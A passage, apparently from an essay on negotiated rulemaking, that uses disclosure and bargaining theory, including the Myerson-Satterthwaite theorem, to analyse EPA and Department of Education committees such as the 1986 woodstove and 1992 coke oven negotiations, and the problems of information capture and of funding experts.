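Suppose instead that half of the high-cost firms have no proof, perhaps because they have never installed the control. Out of 100 firms, 50 have low costs and stay silent, 25 have high costs and prove it, and 25 have high costs but can't prove it, so they are silent too. The chance that a silent firm has high costs is then 25 in 75, or one third, and its expected cost is 40. The committee can infer that a silent firm is less likely to have high costs, but it can no longer tell which kind of firm it is facing.

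| Share of high-cost firms without proof | Chance of high cost after silence | Expected cost after silence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| One tenth | 9% | 25 |
| Half | 33% | 40 |
| All | 50% | 50 |

Members who disagree about the share in the first column will interpret a firm's silence differently. An advocate who thinks nearly every firm keeps good records will put a silent firm's cost at about 25, while a more trusting agency official might put it at 40. The firm can't settle the disagreement by saying it has no data, because a low-cost firm would say that too.

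Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, analysed this kind of silence in company managers. Managers often keep quiet about earnings forecasts whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. If investors can't be sure that a manager has a forecast, they can't tell whether a silent manager has a bad forecast or none at all.

A firm may also have proof but lose by releasing it, for instance because competitors would learn from it. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) deals with selective disclosure by managers who could prove what they know. Return to the firm with a cost of 80, and suppose that opening its accounts would do it 45 worth of damage. If the committee takes silence to mean 20, the firm raises the committee's estimate by 60 when it discloses. If each point on the estimate is worth one unit to the firm,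 disclosing is worth the damage. If the committee takes silence to mean 50, the firm gains only 30 and keeps its accounts closed. Either expectation can sustain itself, so a committee that habitually gives silent firms the benefit of the doubt may get less evidence than a suspicious one. (If the damage exceeded 60, suspicion would achieve nothing.)

Refiners on the gasoline committee faced this kind of loss when they objected to the EPA publishing their baseline standards. Kerwin and Langbein's interviews suggest that silence on real committees had several causes, and participants mentioned withholding most often. If unravelling had worked fully, nobody would have withheld relevant information. But participants were reporting what they believed others knew, and a distrustful participant might suspect withholding where there was none.

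Milgrom also considered a listener who can absorb only some of the data, in which case the interested party reports its most favourable results. If a firm has run ten tests and the committee has time for three, the firm will present its best three, and the committee should assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three. That inference works only if the committee knows the firm ran ten tests. Milgrom thought it would be promising to model a seller whose number of results nobody can verify, but he left that case open.

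### When both sides expect to win

Parties who disagree about the facts can still make a deal if they expect similar outcomes without one. Suppose a strict rule would cost the firms 100, milder rules would cost them less, and each rule would be worth as much to the advocates as it costs the firms. If the talks fail, the agency may issue the strict rule, and the two sides will fight over it in court at a cost of 5 each. The firms think there is a 40% chance that the agency will issue the rule and the courts will uphold it, while the advocates think the chance is 70%.

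If the firms fight, they expect to lose 40 from the rule and 5 from the lawsuit, so they will accept a rule that costs them at most 45. The advocates expect to gain 70 from fighting and spend 5, so they will hold out for a rule worth at least 65. Economists call the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal the bargaining range. Here it is empty, so even a skilled facilitator could not find a compromise.

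Now suppose the two sides run tests together, and the results raise the firms' estimate to 50% and lower the advocates' to 58%. The firms will then accept up to 55 and the advocates will settle for 53, so a deal is possible.

| Firms' estimate | Advocates' estimate | Firms accept at most | Advocates accept at least | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 45 | 65 | None |
| 50% | 58% | 55 | 53 | 53 to 55 |
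| 50% | 50% | 55 | 45 | 45 to 55 |
| 70% | 40% | 75 | 35 | 35 to 75 |

If p is the firms' estimate and q the advocates', the firms accept at most 100p + 5 and the advocates at least 100q − 5. A deal is therefore possible whenever q exceeds p by no more than ten percentage points. That limit is the combined cost of the two lawsuits that a deal avoids, divided by the 100 at stake. The parties don't have to agree on the odds, and wrong estimates don't prevent a deal if both sides are pessimistic, as in the last row. Higher stakes make the same disagreement more likely to prevent a deal. If the rule were worth 1,000 and the lawsuits still cost 5 each, q could exceed p by no more than one percentage point.

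Private knowledge and distrust partly explain why the two sides' estimates of the rule's chances in court differ. The firms may put the chances at 40% because they have test data showing that the control does not work, and they expect a court to take the data as seriously as one took International Harvester's in 1973. If they tell the advocates that the rule will never survive in court, the advocates will reasonably reply that any industry would say that, and stay at 70%. The firms could show them the data instead, but that brings back the problems of proof and secrecy.

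Even after the tests, the deal is fragile. If the parties split the difference at 54, each side gains only 1 over what it expected from fighting, which might not cover the extra cost of negotiating.

The example assumes that neither side learns anything from the other's stubbornness. If the advocates think the firms know more than they do, the firms' real willingness to go to court should make the advocates less confident. But a firm that expected to lose might also threaten a lawsuit, hoping for a better offer.

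### The Myerson and Satterthwaite theorem

Overconfidence is not the only obstacle. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that worthwhile deals can fail even when the parties are perfectly rational and agree on all the odds. They considered the simplest possible bargain, in which a buyer may pay a seller for a single object, and made these assumptions:

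- Each party knows what the object is worth to itself, and sees the other's valuation as a random draw from a known range in which every value is possible.
- The two valuations are independent of each other.
- The two ranges overlap.
- Both parties are risk neutral, and the value each puts on the object does not depend on how much money it has.
- Either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose by it.
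- No outsider puts in money.

Under these conditions, the theorem rules out any bargaining procedure that transfers the object exactly when the buyer values it more. The proof covers every procedure, including offers, counteroffers and confidential talks with a mediator, because it relies on the revelation principle. Under this principle, any equilibrium of any procedure has an equivalent in which both parties confidentially report their valuations to a coordinator, who applies a fixed rule, and each party does best by reporting honestly. The proof therefore only has to rule out procedures of this kind.

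It is expensive to get a buyer and a seller to reveal their true valuations. Suppose each valuation could be anything from 0 to 100, and the seller's is 40 and the buyer's is 60. One way to make both tell the truth is to charge the buyer the seller's reported valuation and pay the seller the buyer's reported valuation. Neither can then improve its price by lying. But the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, so each gains 20. The trade creates only 20 in total, so somebody else has to supply the other 20.

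Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated the smallest average subsidy that would make every worthwhile trade happen. It is the integral of F(t)(1 − G(t)) from the buyer's lowest possible valuation to the seller's highest, where F(t) is the chance that the seller's valuation is below t and G(t) is the chance that the buyer's is. The subsidy is positive whenever the two ranges of valuations overlap. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely for both parties, the subsidy is one sixth, the same as the average gain from trade.

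Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in that case completes a trade only when the buyer values the object at least a quarter of the range more than the seller does. In a simple game that achieves this, each side names a price, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. On the 0 to 100 scale, a seller who values the object at 40 will ask for about 52, and a buyer who values it at 60 will offer about 48. They miss out on a joint gain of 20 because the seller asks for more than its own value and the buyer offers less. A buyer who values the object at 70 would offer 55, and the trade would go through.

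The theorem still leaves room for many worthwhile agreements when information is private. In the same example, about 44% of worthwhile trades fail, but they are the ones with the least to gain, so the parties still capture about 84% of the possible gains. The result also depends on a continuous range of values. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a counterexample in which the seller's valuation is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal odds. A fixed price of 2 then produces every worthwhile trade. For the same reason, the theorem would not apply to the firm whose cost is either 20 or 80.

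### How committees differ from one buyer and one seller

On a committee, the "object" might be a monitoring requirement that the firms would accept in return for the right concession, which takes the place of money. Several features of real rulemaking make the theorem a poor guide to how often such exchanges fail.

Committees usually negotiate many issues at once. Harter saw this as an advantage, because each side can give way on what it cares about least. A package may even be so good for everyone that neither side could plausibly prefer no deal. In the theorem's terms, there is then no overlap, and nobody has to reveal anything. But extra issues also give the parties more to hide. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, call two parties negotiating over two assets a minimal departure from the classical setting, but even then each party's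 private information has three dimensions.

Parties also negotiate with each other repeatedly. If a trade association exaggerates costs in one negotiation, others may use those figures to challenge it in the next, after its members have complied and the true costs are known. Grossman chose one-off dealings as the case in which a seller is most tempted to mislead, so repeated dealings should make claims more believable. They won't help much if nobody checks the old figures or if the firms don't expect to need anyone's trust again.

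Most importantly, the agency can act alone. In the theorem, a party that refuses to trade keeps what it had, but a firm that leaves a committee may still get a rule, possibly a worse one. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had already found procedures that achieve every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, provided that some parties can be left expecting to do worse than they would with no trade. An agency can put firms in roughly that position if it is certain to regulate, but not if firms expect it to do nothing.

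The assumption about risk matters too. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a party's wealth doesn't affect how much it values the object, and found that fully efficient trade can be possible. According to the abstract of a later version, sufficiently strong risk aversion can have the same effect. Firms planning large investments often dislike uncertainty about future rules, so some would probably pay more for a settled rule than the average outcome of a lawsuit would justify.

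The theorem concerns private values, such as what a requirement costs one firm. Agreement is harder when a firm knows better than the advocates how well a control works, because that knowledge affects how much the advocates should want the control. The advocates may then treat the firm's willingness to accept a requirement as a sign that the requirement is useless.

Adding members does not necessarily help either. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several proofs that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. In a market, a seller who asks too much loses the sale to another seller. Under a consensus rule, each interest keeps its veto, so the others cannot reach agreement without it, even if it demands too much.

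The theorem still applies when a facilitator merely relays confidential messages, because the revelation principle already allows for such a facilitator. The neutral expert whom ACUS suggested in 1985 would evaluate the confidential data, and so check claims that the other parties can't check themselves. An agency could also pay for the expert and so act as the outsider who puts in money.

### What past cases can test

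Case histories can test some narrower predictions, but they can't test the theorem directly or show how many worthwhile deals failed, because nobody observes the parties' true valuations.

If the cheap-talk account is right, members should change position after seeing evidence they can check and largely ignore unsupported claims about cost. Freeman and Langbein's figure for disputes resolved with data isn't enough to test this, because it includes compromises. Minutes that record a member's position before and after particular data arrived would be better evidence.

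The theory also predicts that firms will disclose more when the other parties know what data exist. A committee that starts with an inventory of each firm's tests should therefore obtain more information than one that only asks for whatever is relevant. The improvement should be largest where disclosure does the firm little commercial harm.

The bargaining example implies that talks should fail when each side is confident of winning in court, and revive when a ruling, a deadline or a shared study brings their expectations closer. The benzene negotiation seems to fit this badly, since both sides should have learned a good deal about their chances from the Supreme Court's earlier decision. But that decision may have left them with different expectations of the next court's ruling. Checking this would require each side's private estimates from the time, which parties seldom write down where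 an opponent might read them.

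## What happens if the committee fails to agree

Negotiators sometimes explain what they expected to happen if talks failed. David Doniger, a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sat on two of the EPA's first committees. His *Negotiated Rulemaking at EPA* (1987) described why each party had joined the talks. In the discussion afterwards, Harter added that everybody who negotiates considers what they could get from another process.

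One of Doniger's committees set the penalties that truck makers would pay for selling engines that missed an emission standard. NRDC wanted the penalties because it thought a court would then be more willing to order standards based on the best engines on the market. The truck makers rejected that argument, but they feared a last-minute fault could keep a new engine off the market, and a penalty would let them sell it while they fixed the fault. Near the end, the industry named the highest penalty it could accept and the largest share of engine makers that could be paying it, and NRDC named its own minimum. An official from the White House budget office tried formulas on a portable computer until one satisfied everybody. Nobody could check whether these limits were real, but a party that exaggerated too much risked losing a deal it wanted, which probably kept the exaggeration down.

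### Woodstove standards, 1986

Doniger's other committee dealt with woodstoves. Americans were installing between two-thirds of a million and a million a year, and in some parts of the country their smoke had become a dominant source of air pollution. In 1984 NRDC and the State of New York sued the EPA over a group of compounds in smoke, some of them carcinogenic. To settle the case, the EPA agreed to propose a woodstove standard by January 1987 and issue it a year later, with or without a negotiation. At a meeting about the litigation, NRDC and the lawyer for the Wood Heating Alliance, the manufacturers' trade association, found that both sides favoured negotiating.

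The manufacturers worried about having to meet a different standard in each state. Oregon and Colorado had already set different ones. Colorado also limited carbon monoxide, adjusted its results for altitude, and gave different weight to fast and slow burning. Oregon expected certification to cost $6,000 for each stove design, a serious expense for small companies if every state wanted its own tests. Colorado had agreed to accept stoves that Oregon had approved, so the manufacturers worried more about states that had yet to set standards. Montana proposed its own programme in February 1986, and several towns already had rules.

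A federal standard would not stop a state from setting a stricter one. Unusually for an industry, the manufacturers therefore wanted a national rule strict enough that other states wouldn't set their own. The state officials on the committee understood this and, according to Doniger, kept promising to join in a good federal standard and threatening to go their own way if there was a bad one or none.

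NRDC had its own reason to prefer a committee, since the EPA normally wrote such standards through technical exchanges with the industry, which outsiders could hardly follow.

Oregon also supplied much of the evidence. According to *Oregon's woodstove certification program*, an article in an air pollution journal, the state built an extensive database on emissions and efficiency while writing its rules, which it adopted in June 1984. The rules required new stoves to cut particulate emissions by 50% by July 1986 and by 75% two years later. To work out what good stoves could achieve, EPA staff started from 26 models that had passed Oregon's 1986 test. The Alliance preferred a cheaper test method, but the committee chose Oregon's as its reference because far more data existed for it. Laboratories could use the cheaper method if they showed that its results were equivalent.

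The committee met six times between March and August 1986. At the fourth meeting, the three main groups put forward the proposals in the first three rows of the table below. Catalytic stoves, which burn off smoke with a coated element, have lower limits partly because the element wears out.

| | Catalytic stoves (grams per hour) | Other stoves (grams per hour) | Starting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
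| EPA | 4, tightening later | 9, tightening later | July 1988 and July 1990 |
| Wood Heating Alliance | 4.3 | 12.7 | January 1989 |
| NRDC, states and a consumer group | 3, then 2 | 7, then 5 | July 1988 and July 1990 |
| Agreement | 4, then 3 | 9, then 7.5 | July 1988 and July 1990 |

(The Alliance weighted fast and slow burning differently, so its 4.3 was about as strict as the EPA's 4. The committee later converted the agreed limits to another weighting, which changed some of the numbers.)

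The manufacturers cared at least as much about timing as about the limits. They sold most of their stoves in one season, so they could lose a year's production if the test laboratories had a backlog of a few months. The Alliance obtained a provision for temporary certification, based on a manufacturer's own test data, whenever the backlog exceeded six months. It also wanted manufacturers to be present when laboratories tested their stoves. The EPA, NRDC and NRDC's allies tentatively agreed, provided that stoves that had passed were subject to random re-tests. Several participants told Kerwin and Langbein (1995) that they had worried about the smaller manufacturers, and the committee gave firms making fewer than 2,000 stoves a year an extra year for a limited number of stoves.

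At the fifth meeting the Alliance suggested that it might withdraw. It stayed after the EPA replied that it would write a stricter standard if the Alliance left, and a representative of state air officials reminded the Alliance that several states had standards waiting.

A stove manufacturer might have had a good case in court. Caldart and Ashford (1999), in *Negotiation as a Means of Developing and Implementing Environmental and Occupational Health and Safety Policy*, question whether the Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate a stove in somebody's living room as a "stationary source". But winning would have removed the federal rule and brought back the threat of many state rules, so even a strong lawsuit could have been a poor alternative to agreement.

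Caldart and Ashford are less satisfied with the content of the rule, because they think separate limits for the two kinds of stove missed a chance to spread the cleaner technology. Funk's complaint about data as bargaining chips came from the same negotiation. In the committee's defence, Oregon already had separate limits, and nobody knew how durable the catalysts would be. The head of a group that promotes cleaner wood heating later wrote in Biodiesel Magazine's *Wood Stoves and Washington Lobbyists* that most of the industry acknowledges the 1988 rule saved it from a patchwork of state rules. He was arguing for tougher standards at the time, but his account fits what the manufacturers feared in 1986.

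### Reporting on recycled byproducts, 2017

The Toxic Substances Control Act lets the EPA require manufacturers to report which chemicals they make and how much. In 2016, Congress amended the Act and told the EPA to negotiate a proposed rule "limiting the reporting requirements" for inorganic byproducts that are later recycled, reused or reprocessed. SGIA (2017), a printing trade association that attended one of the meetings, described a committee of the EPA, tribes, states, environmental and health groups, manufacturers and recyclers.

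The manufacturers and recyclers wanted to report less. Members discussed several options, such as letting firms report byproducts by category or cutting back the questions about how customers use them. The environmental groups had little to gain from any of these, because the existing rule already produced the information and would stay in force if the talks failed.

The EPA then made refusal even safer for the environmental groups. *EPA Punts on Meaningful Revisions to TSCA Reporting of Recycled Byproducts*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, says the agency decided to pursue a rule only if every party agreed, which gave those groups "an effective veto". The firm considers the effort doomed from that point. *EPA's Federal Advisory Committee for the Negotiated Rulemaking*, by the Recycled Materials Association, a trade group, similarly blames the stalemate partly on members' unequal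 interest in deregulation. Both accounts take the industry's side, but an environmental group could accept nearly all of what they say and still think it had been right to refuse.

Bergeson & Campbell, another law firm, reports that the EPA wanted the changes in place for the 2020 round of reporting, which meant reaching agreement by October 2017. The environmental groups lost nothing if the committee missed that date. The committee met three times and gave up in October, according to EPA's *Negotiated Rulemaking Committee* (2017), although Bergeson & Campbell's *Inorganic byproducts* dates that decision to the September meeting. The EPA then asked the public for ideas on reducing the reporting burden.

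Better information would probably not have saved these talks. If a smelter had proved that reporting its byproducts was very expensive, an environmental group might have believed the figures and still seen no reason to give up the data unless the industry offered something in exchange. The EPA could have changed the groups' position by publishing a draft rule that it intended to propose even if the talks failed. The groups would then have had something to lose by walking out, and a reason to ask the manufacturers which reports mattered least.

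### The Department of Education's committees

In both EPA cases the firms knew things that the other parties did not, so it is hard to tell how much the outside option affected the outcome. The Department of Education's committees are a useful comparison because the Department holds much of the relevant data. It runs the federal student loan programme and can compare graduates' debts with their earnings in federal records.

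The Department of Education often has to negotiate because, as Carey notes, section 492 of the Higher Education Act requires it in certain circumstances. The section also requires the Department to bring its own draft to the committee and, if it later departs from an agreement, to explain why in writing. If the committee fails to agree, the Department can write the proposal alone. The committees usually define consensus as the absence of any dissent, so a single member can prevent agreement.

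The Education Department's committees failed in 2013, 2018 and 2022 to agree on "gainful employment", the rule for when career programmes should lose federal aid because their graduates earn too little to repay their loans. Each time the Department went ahead alone, issuing a rule in 2014, repealing it in 2019 and issuing a new one in 2023. One likely reason for the failures is that the side that disliked the current draft could refuse it, sue, and hope that the next administration would reverse it, while the side that liked the draft had no need to compromise. Hidden data can't explain much of the disagreement.

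Committees have reached agreement more readily where Congress had already settled the main question. In 2021 Congress changed the law that limits the share of for-profit colleges' revenue coming from federal funds, so that the limit counted more kinds of federal money. The 2022 committee that failed to agree on gainful employment did agree on rules for this limit. In 2025 Congress set new limits on student borrowing and a new earnings test for programmes. One committee agreed on rules for the loan limits that November, and another agreed on rules for the earnings test in January 2026. But a committee in the summer of 2025 failed to agree on changes to which employers qualify for a loan forgiveness programme for public servants. Congress had not asked for those changes, and the Department issued its own rule in October.

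These are only a few cases, and the Department chooses the negotiators, so more agreeable members might also explain the recent successes. Still, a statute removes both sides' option of waiting for a new administration. A college that dislikes an earnings test can expect a new administration to drop a regulation more readily than Congress would repeal a law.

### Deadlines and the agency's own draft

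A deadline pressures parties to agree only if they would dislike what follows it. Congress tried to create that pressure for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for making steel and leak toxic gases around their doors. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act told the EPA to set limits by the end of 1992. For the limits that would apply from 1998, Congress specified the loosest standard the EPA could choose and a stricter default that would take effect if the agency missed the date. Caldart and Ashford report the committee's calculation that, for most ovens, the loosest standard allowed about 5% of doors to leak and the default allowed 3%.

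The steel companies, unions, states and environmental groups reached agreement by October 1992, after about a year of talks. An EPA official said the agency had never before managed to deal with the economic and technical issues. Caldart and Ashford give Congress more of the credit, because it had already set the dates and the minimum cuts.

An agency can create similar pressure with its own draft if the parties believe it would issue it. In the woodstove talks, the EPA circulated papers on the technical issues and presented a sample rule at the third meeting. The threat to issue a rule without agreement was believable because the EPA's settlement with NRDC required it to issue one. On the byproducts committee, by contrast, the EPA had in effect promised to do nothing without consensus.

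Fear of the agency can bring opponents together even when the agency takes no part in the negotiations. Pesticide makers and environmental groups once negotiated changes to the pesticide law and deliberately kept the EPA out. An industry negotiator said in the discussion of Doniger's paper that shared suspicion of the EPA had helped unite them. But negotiators who leave the agency out may miss information it holds. Environmental groups and companies had also agreed between themselves on standards for cleaning up PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. When they later learned that the EPA had relevant information they hadn't seen, some of them exchanged angry letters.

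### Lawsuits after *Loper Bright*

The strength of a threat to sue depends on how a court would treat the agency's rule. After *Chevron v. NRDC* in 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find the agency's reading persuasive, and Congress can still give an agency discretion, for instance by telling it to set "reasonable" limits. Courts still apply a more lenient test to an agency's factual findings and policy choices.

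In the woodstove rule, whether a stove is a "stationary source" is a question about the statute, so a manufacturer would have a better chance of winning on it today than before. How well a catalyst works after 5,000 hours of use is a question of fact, on which the manufacturer's chances are about the same. Firms therefore gain most when an agency applies an old statute to something Congress did not have in mind.

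A firm may have less reason to share what it knows if it can challenge the agency's authority in court. To show that a standard is unachievable, the firm has to produce evidence, but it can argue that the agency has no authority without disclosing its test results.

The effect of *Loper Bright* on settlement is less obvious. If both sides lower their estimates of the agency's chances in court by the same amount, a deal is as easy to reach as before, but on terms that suit the firms better. If the firms lower theirs much more than the advocates do, the gap between their estimates may exceed what they would save by avoiding a lawsuit, making a deal harder to reach. Such disagreements seem most likely in the next few years, while judges are still working out how much discretion particular statutes give agencies. Advocates can also use *Loper Bright* to challenge an agency that loosens a rule,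 so it could help either side on the Department of Education's committees.

### Agreement without disclosure

A strong threat may get a firm to sign an agreement without revealing what it knows. Suppose an agency has threatened to impose a very strict rule, and the committee offers a looser one because its other members believe the strict rule would ruin the firm. If the firm knows it could meet the strict rule cheaply, it will accept the offer and keep quiet. Threats give a firm a reason to share what it knows only when a rule is harder to meet than others think.

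Caldart and Ashford suspect that something like this happened with coke ovens. The steel industry warned that most plants would close if they had to stay below Congress's percentages at all times. The unions, which wanted to keep jobs and also to reduce their members' exposure, apparently helped to persuade the environmental groups that the warning was sound. The committee took the loosest limits that Congress allowed and turned them into 30-day averages, so that a plant could exceed them on bad days if it did better on others. Congress had asked for the lowest emission rate that any comparable plant achieved. One plant in Virginia, with a different kind of oven, could run with no leaking doors at all, but the committee considered only the older design. The law does let the EPA treat different types of plant separately. But Caldart and Ashford think that even the older ovens could have done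 better than the agreed limits, and they conclude that the negotiation mainly gave the industry a weaker standard than Congress had ordered. (The EPA's negotiators believed the opposite, that it would cut emissions by more than an ordinary rulemaking.)

The woodstove manufacturers weren't especially forthcoming either. The Alliance at one point asked for exemptions covering 300,000 stoves, nearly its whole estimate of a year's production. A few months later, the EPA put annual production at 800,000. One manufacturer said privately that there should be no exemptions at all. Much of the committee's information came from Oregon's tests, and the EPA got cost and sales figures by using its legal power to demand them.

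The objection is serious, but its force depends on what a firm must do to get the agency's draft relaxed. If the agency relaxes it only for firms that prove they need relief, a strict draft has the same effect as the sceptical listener in Milgrom's theory. A firm that keeps quiet because its costs are low gets the strict rule, which it can afford. The coke oven committee seems to have granted relief without requiring such proof, although the unions' support was some evidence, since their members worked at the ovens.

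This works only if proof exists and firms believe the agency would change its draft in response. Firms that expect the same rule regardless have no reason to share evidence. The agency could therefore publish its draft with a list of the evidence that would change it.

The agency also has to keep checking after everyone has signed, because firms no longer have the same reason to cooperate once a rule is in force. EPA's *Compliance Requirements for 1988 NSPS for Residential Wood Heaters* explains that, under the woodstove rule, an accredited laboratory had to test each model line before a manufacturer could sell it. Random re-tests were supposed to show whether the stoves in shops performed as well as the ones tested in the laboratory. During the negotiation, NRDC had worried that these audits would depend on the EPA's budget, and the EPA carried out none in the three decades after the rule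 came out.

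## Who sits at the table and who brings expertise

On the woodstove committee, NRDC and its allies could argue from Oregon's test results, so they did not depend on the manufacturers for all their evidence. Where no public body has done the testing, a union or an environmental group may have the same veto as the firms but much less influence over the text of the rule.

Suppose the firms on a committee propose a leak-testing rule (again with invented numbers). Without its clause about where to place the instruments, the rule would give the advocates protection worth 70. The firms' engineers know that the clause reduces this to 30. If the talks fail, the advocates expect protection worth 40.

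Suppose a draft rule is worth 70 to advocates, or 30 if it includes a damaging technical clause, and walking out is worth 40. The draft includes the clause, but advocates without an engineer can't tell. If they consider the two values equally likely, they value the draft at 50 and sign, and end up with 30. If they assume the worst, they walk out and get 40. Advocates with an engineer can find the clause and ask the firms to drop it, and they get 70 if the firms would rather do that than lose the agreement. Advocates can veto the draft in either case, but to improve it they have to know what to change.

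### Information capture

A firm can also gain influence by supplying more material than anyone else has time to read. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) defined information capture as the use of excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a rule.

She traces the problem to how ordinary rulemaking works. An agency must consider everything people submit, and they face no limit on length and no charge for the agency's reading time. Appeals courts, by contrast, limit the length of briefs and even the size of the type. As the material grows longer and more technical, groups with little money fall behind and some drop out, occasionally halfway through. The agency then receives a stream of detailed submissions from one side, which may also sue.

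This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if officials neither sympathize with the industry nor hope to work for it later, as older accounts of capture assumed they did. An official who dislikes the industry's position still has to answer dozens of technical objections, with nobody on the other side to point out that most of them are trivial.

Advocacy groups have two further handicaps. The EPA issues more than 300 rules a year, and environmental groups have a stake in nearly all of them, while a given company cares about only a few. The groups also have to persuade donors that a rule matters, which is harder when the dispute is about the details of a valve.

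Wagner cites preliminary figures from a study she and two colleagues conducted on the EPA's rules for toxic air pollutants. Before the EPA proposed a rule, it recorded an average of 153 meetings, letters and calls with industry, nine with state and local regulators, and 0.7 with public-interest groups. A count of contacts doesn't measure influence, and agencies need not record every contact at this stage. But the gap suggests that the EPA heard almost nothing from public-interest groups before it drafted many of these rules.

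In an interview for an earlier study, a company official told Coglianese that he had spent about nine months turning his firm's own design practices into a 300-page draft regulation. The firm gave it to the EPA before the agency had properly started work, and he thought it had a tremendous effect. The document may well have been accurate and useful to the EPA, but an environmental group would have needed an engineer and a lot of time to find out.

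Wagner does not claim that information capture affects every rule. When a rule attracts public attention, the competing groups have to make their case briefly, and more of them take part. She was also writing about ordinary rulemaking, and a committee changes the situation in some ways. Its members can agree to limit the length of submissions or require a plain summary of each one, and a group that falls behind can refuse to sign until someone explains the material. However, the firms may still bring specialists to every meeting while an advocate comes alone. (Wagner suggests that courts should defer less to an agency when only one side took a vigorous part. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act does not tell judges to check whether a committee's members were evenly matched.)

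### Choosing the interests

The convener gets the first chance to prevent a mismatch. In its 2017 recommendation, ACUS advised agencies to draw on the convener's expertise when selecting members, and to avoid giving some members unequal power. During the usual interviews, a convener could also ask each likely member what kinds of evidence it could analyse and how long that would take. If no critic of the industry could read the main data, the agency would know before the first meeting that it needed to find help.

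A convener can't do much when Congress asks for too many interests to be represented. For the No Child Left Behind committees, Congress wanted the Department of Education to include representatives of migrant children, homeless children and children still learning English, along with civil rights groups, test publishers, private schools and religious organizations. Interests like these are hard to define and even harder to represent. *Enlightened Regulatory Capture* (Thaw, 2014) cites the legal scholar Danielle Holley-Walker, who found that the Department had designated seven of one committee's 22 members as representing students, but that five of those seven worked for schools or states.

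The four non-profit groups and the parent who sued in 2002 wanted the court to invalidate the committee's membership. The court dismissed the case, and they filed it again. According to Schuck and Kochevar, the federal appeals court in Washington ended the case in 2005 on the question of standing, meaning whether the plaintiffs were entitled to sue. No court decided whether the membership was fair. Section 570 generally bars courts from reviewing how an agency sets up a committee, so a group that fails to get a seat usually has to wait and challenge the final rule.

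Schuck and Kochevar conclude that negotiation works best with a moderate number of parties that have well-defined, conflicting interests. Adding parties makes talks more expensive and useful bargains less likely. Thaw explains the trouble differently. The same Act required the Department of the Interior to negotiate rules for schools funded by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and that committee, with 19 tribal and six federal representatives, reached consensus after five meetings in five months. Interior could not write the rule without negotiating, whereas the Department of Education could go ahead alone if its talks failed. Thaw thinks this difference gave Interior's committee more authority and Interior more reason to listen to it.

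One of Thaw's own cases fits Schuck and Kochevar's explanation better. The National Park Service negotiated a rule on off-road vehicles at the Cape Cod National Seashore, where the vehicles endangered protected birds. The Park Service could write its own rule if the talks failed. All 23 members of the negotiating committee had a veto, yet they agreed after three two-day meetings. They knew what they wanted from the beach, and all disliked the existing rule.

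Holley-Walker also blames the consensus requirement, which gives an agency a reason to seat fewer people who are likely to disagree. This could also leave the committee with less expertise, because the critic who understands the evidence best may be the most likely to withhold consent.

### Paying for an expert

Members normally cover their own expenses, but an agency may pay for a member's expert. Under section 568(c) of the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees* title, the agency may pay a member's travel costs, reasonable compensation and "expenses to obtain technical assistance" if the member certifies "a lack of adequate financial resources to participate in the committee" and the agency determines that the member's participation is "necessary to assure an adequate representation of the member's interest".

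The wording seems to let the member choose the expert. This helps a group that distrusts the firms, since such a group may not trust the agency's engineers much either.

The test has gaps, though. It depends partly on whether a member can afford to participate, and an agency could count only the cost of attending meetings, not the cost of understanding what happens there. A small group might also fail the second condition because a richer group with similar views already has a seat. Even when a member meets both conditions, the agency may decline to pay. The member probably cannot challenge that refusal in court, because section 570 bars judicial review of agency actions "assisting" a committee.

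The 1990 Act let ACUS help pay the expenses of negotiations, including those of committee members, but Congress removed those provisions in 1996. The U.S. Code now authorizes Congress to appropriate whatever the procedure needs, but this authorization doesn't itself provide money. An agency may accept gifts for a negotiation if they create no conflict of interest, so a charitable foundation could pay for an advocate's toxicologist. A gift from one of the regulated firms would be much harder to justify.

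Groups with similar interests can also form a caucus and share an expert. Four groups with $15,000 each could together pay for a $50,000 analysis that none could afford alone. This works well as long as the groups have the same questions. On the coke oven committee, an expert working for both the unions and the environmental groups would have had to decide whether jobs or clean air came first. Sharing an expert also means that if the expert makes a mistake, every group in the caucus relies on it.

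It is also unclear whether technical help would keep an unhappy party at the table. In the 1980s, the workers' representatives walked out of the EPA's farmworker negotiation. Kerwin and Langbein's interviews did not cover that committee, so they can't show whether the representatives felt technically outmatched or simply disliked the terms on offer. An expert might have helped if they felt outmatched, but probably not if they disliked the terms.

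Even a well-paid expert can analyse only what the firms disclose, unless the parties commission a study together.

### Seats for independent specialists

An agency could instead give seats to specialists who work for none of the parties. The Negotiated Rulemaking Act makes this slightly awkward, because members are supposed to represent interests that the rule will affect, and a university scientist may not represent any. The best-known argument for such seats therefore comes from a committee that operated under a different law.

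In 1996 Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, which, among other things, called for rules to keep electronic health records secure. Congress directed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to "rely on the recommendations" of the National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, an advisory body that dates from the 1950s. The committee had 18 members, most of them from private industry and the rest mainly academic experts. Federal officials served as staff and had no vote. The subcommittee that worked on security had four members from industry and three independent experts.

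The Department proposed a rule in August 1998 and received about 2,350 comments. The committee handled most of the replies, and the final rule came out in February 2003. (Thaw dates the subcommittee's first recommendations to September 1998, a month after the proposal that he says they led to. He probably means September 1997, when its hearings on security ended.)

Thaw argues that this was capture, because Congress had in effect handed the rule to the industry, but that the members used their knowledge for the public's benefit. He draws five conditions from the case:

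- the law requires the agency to adopt the committee's work;
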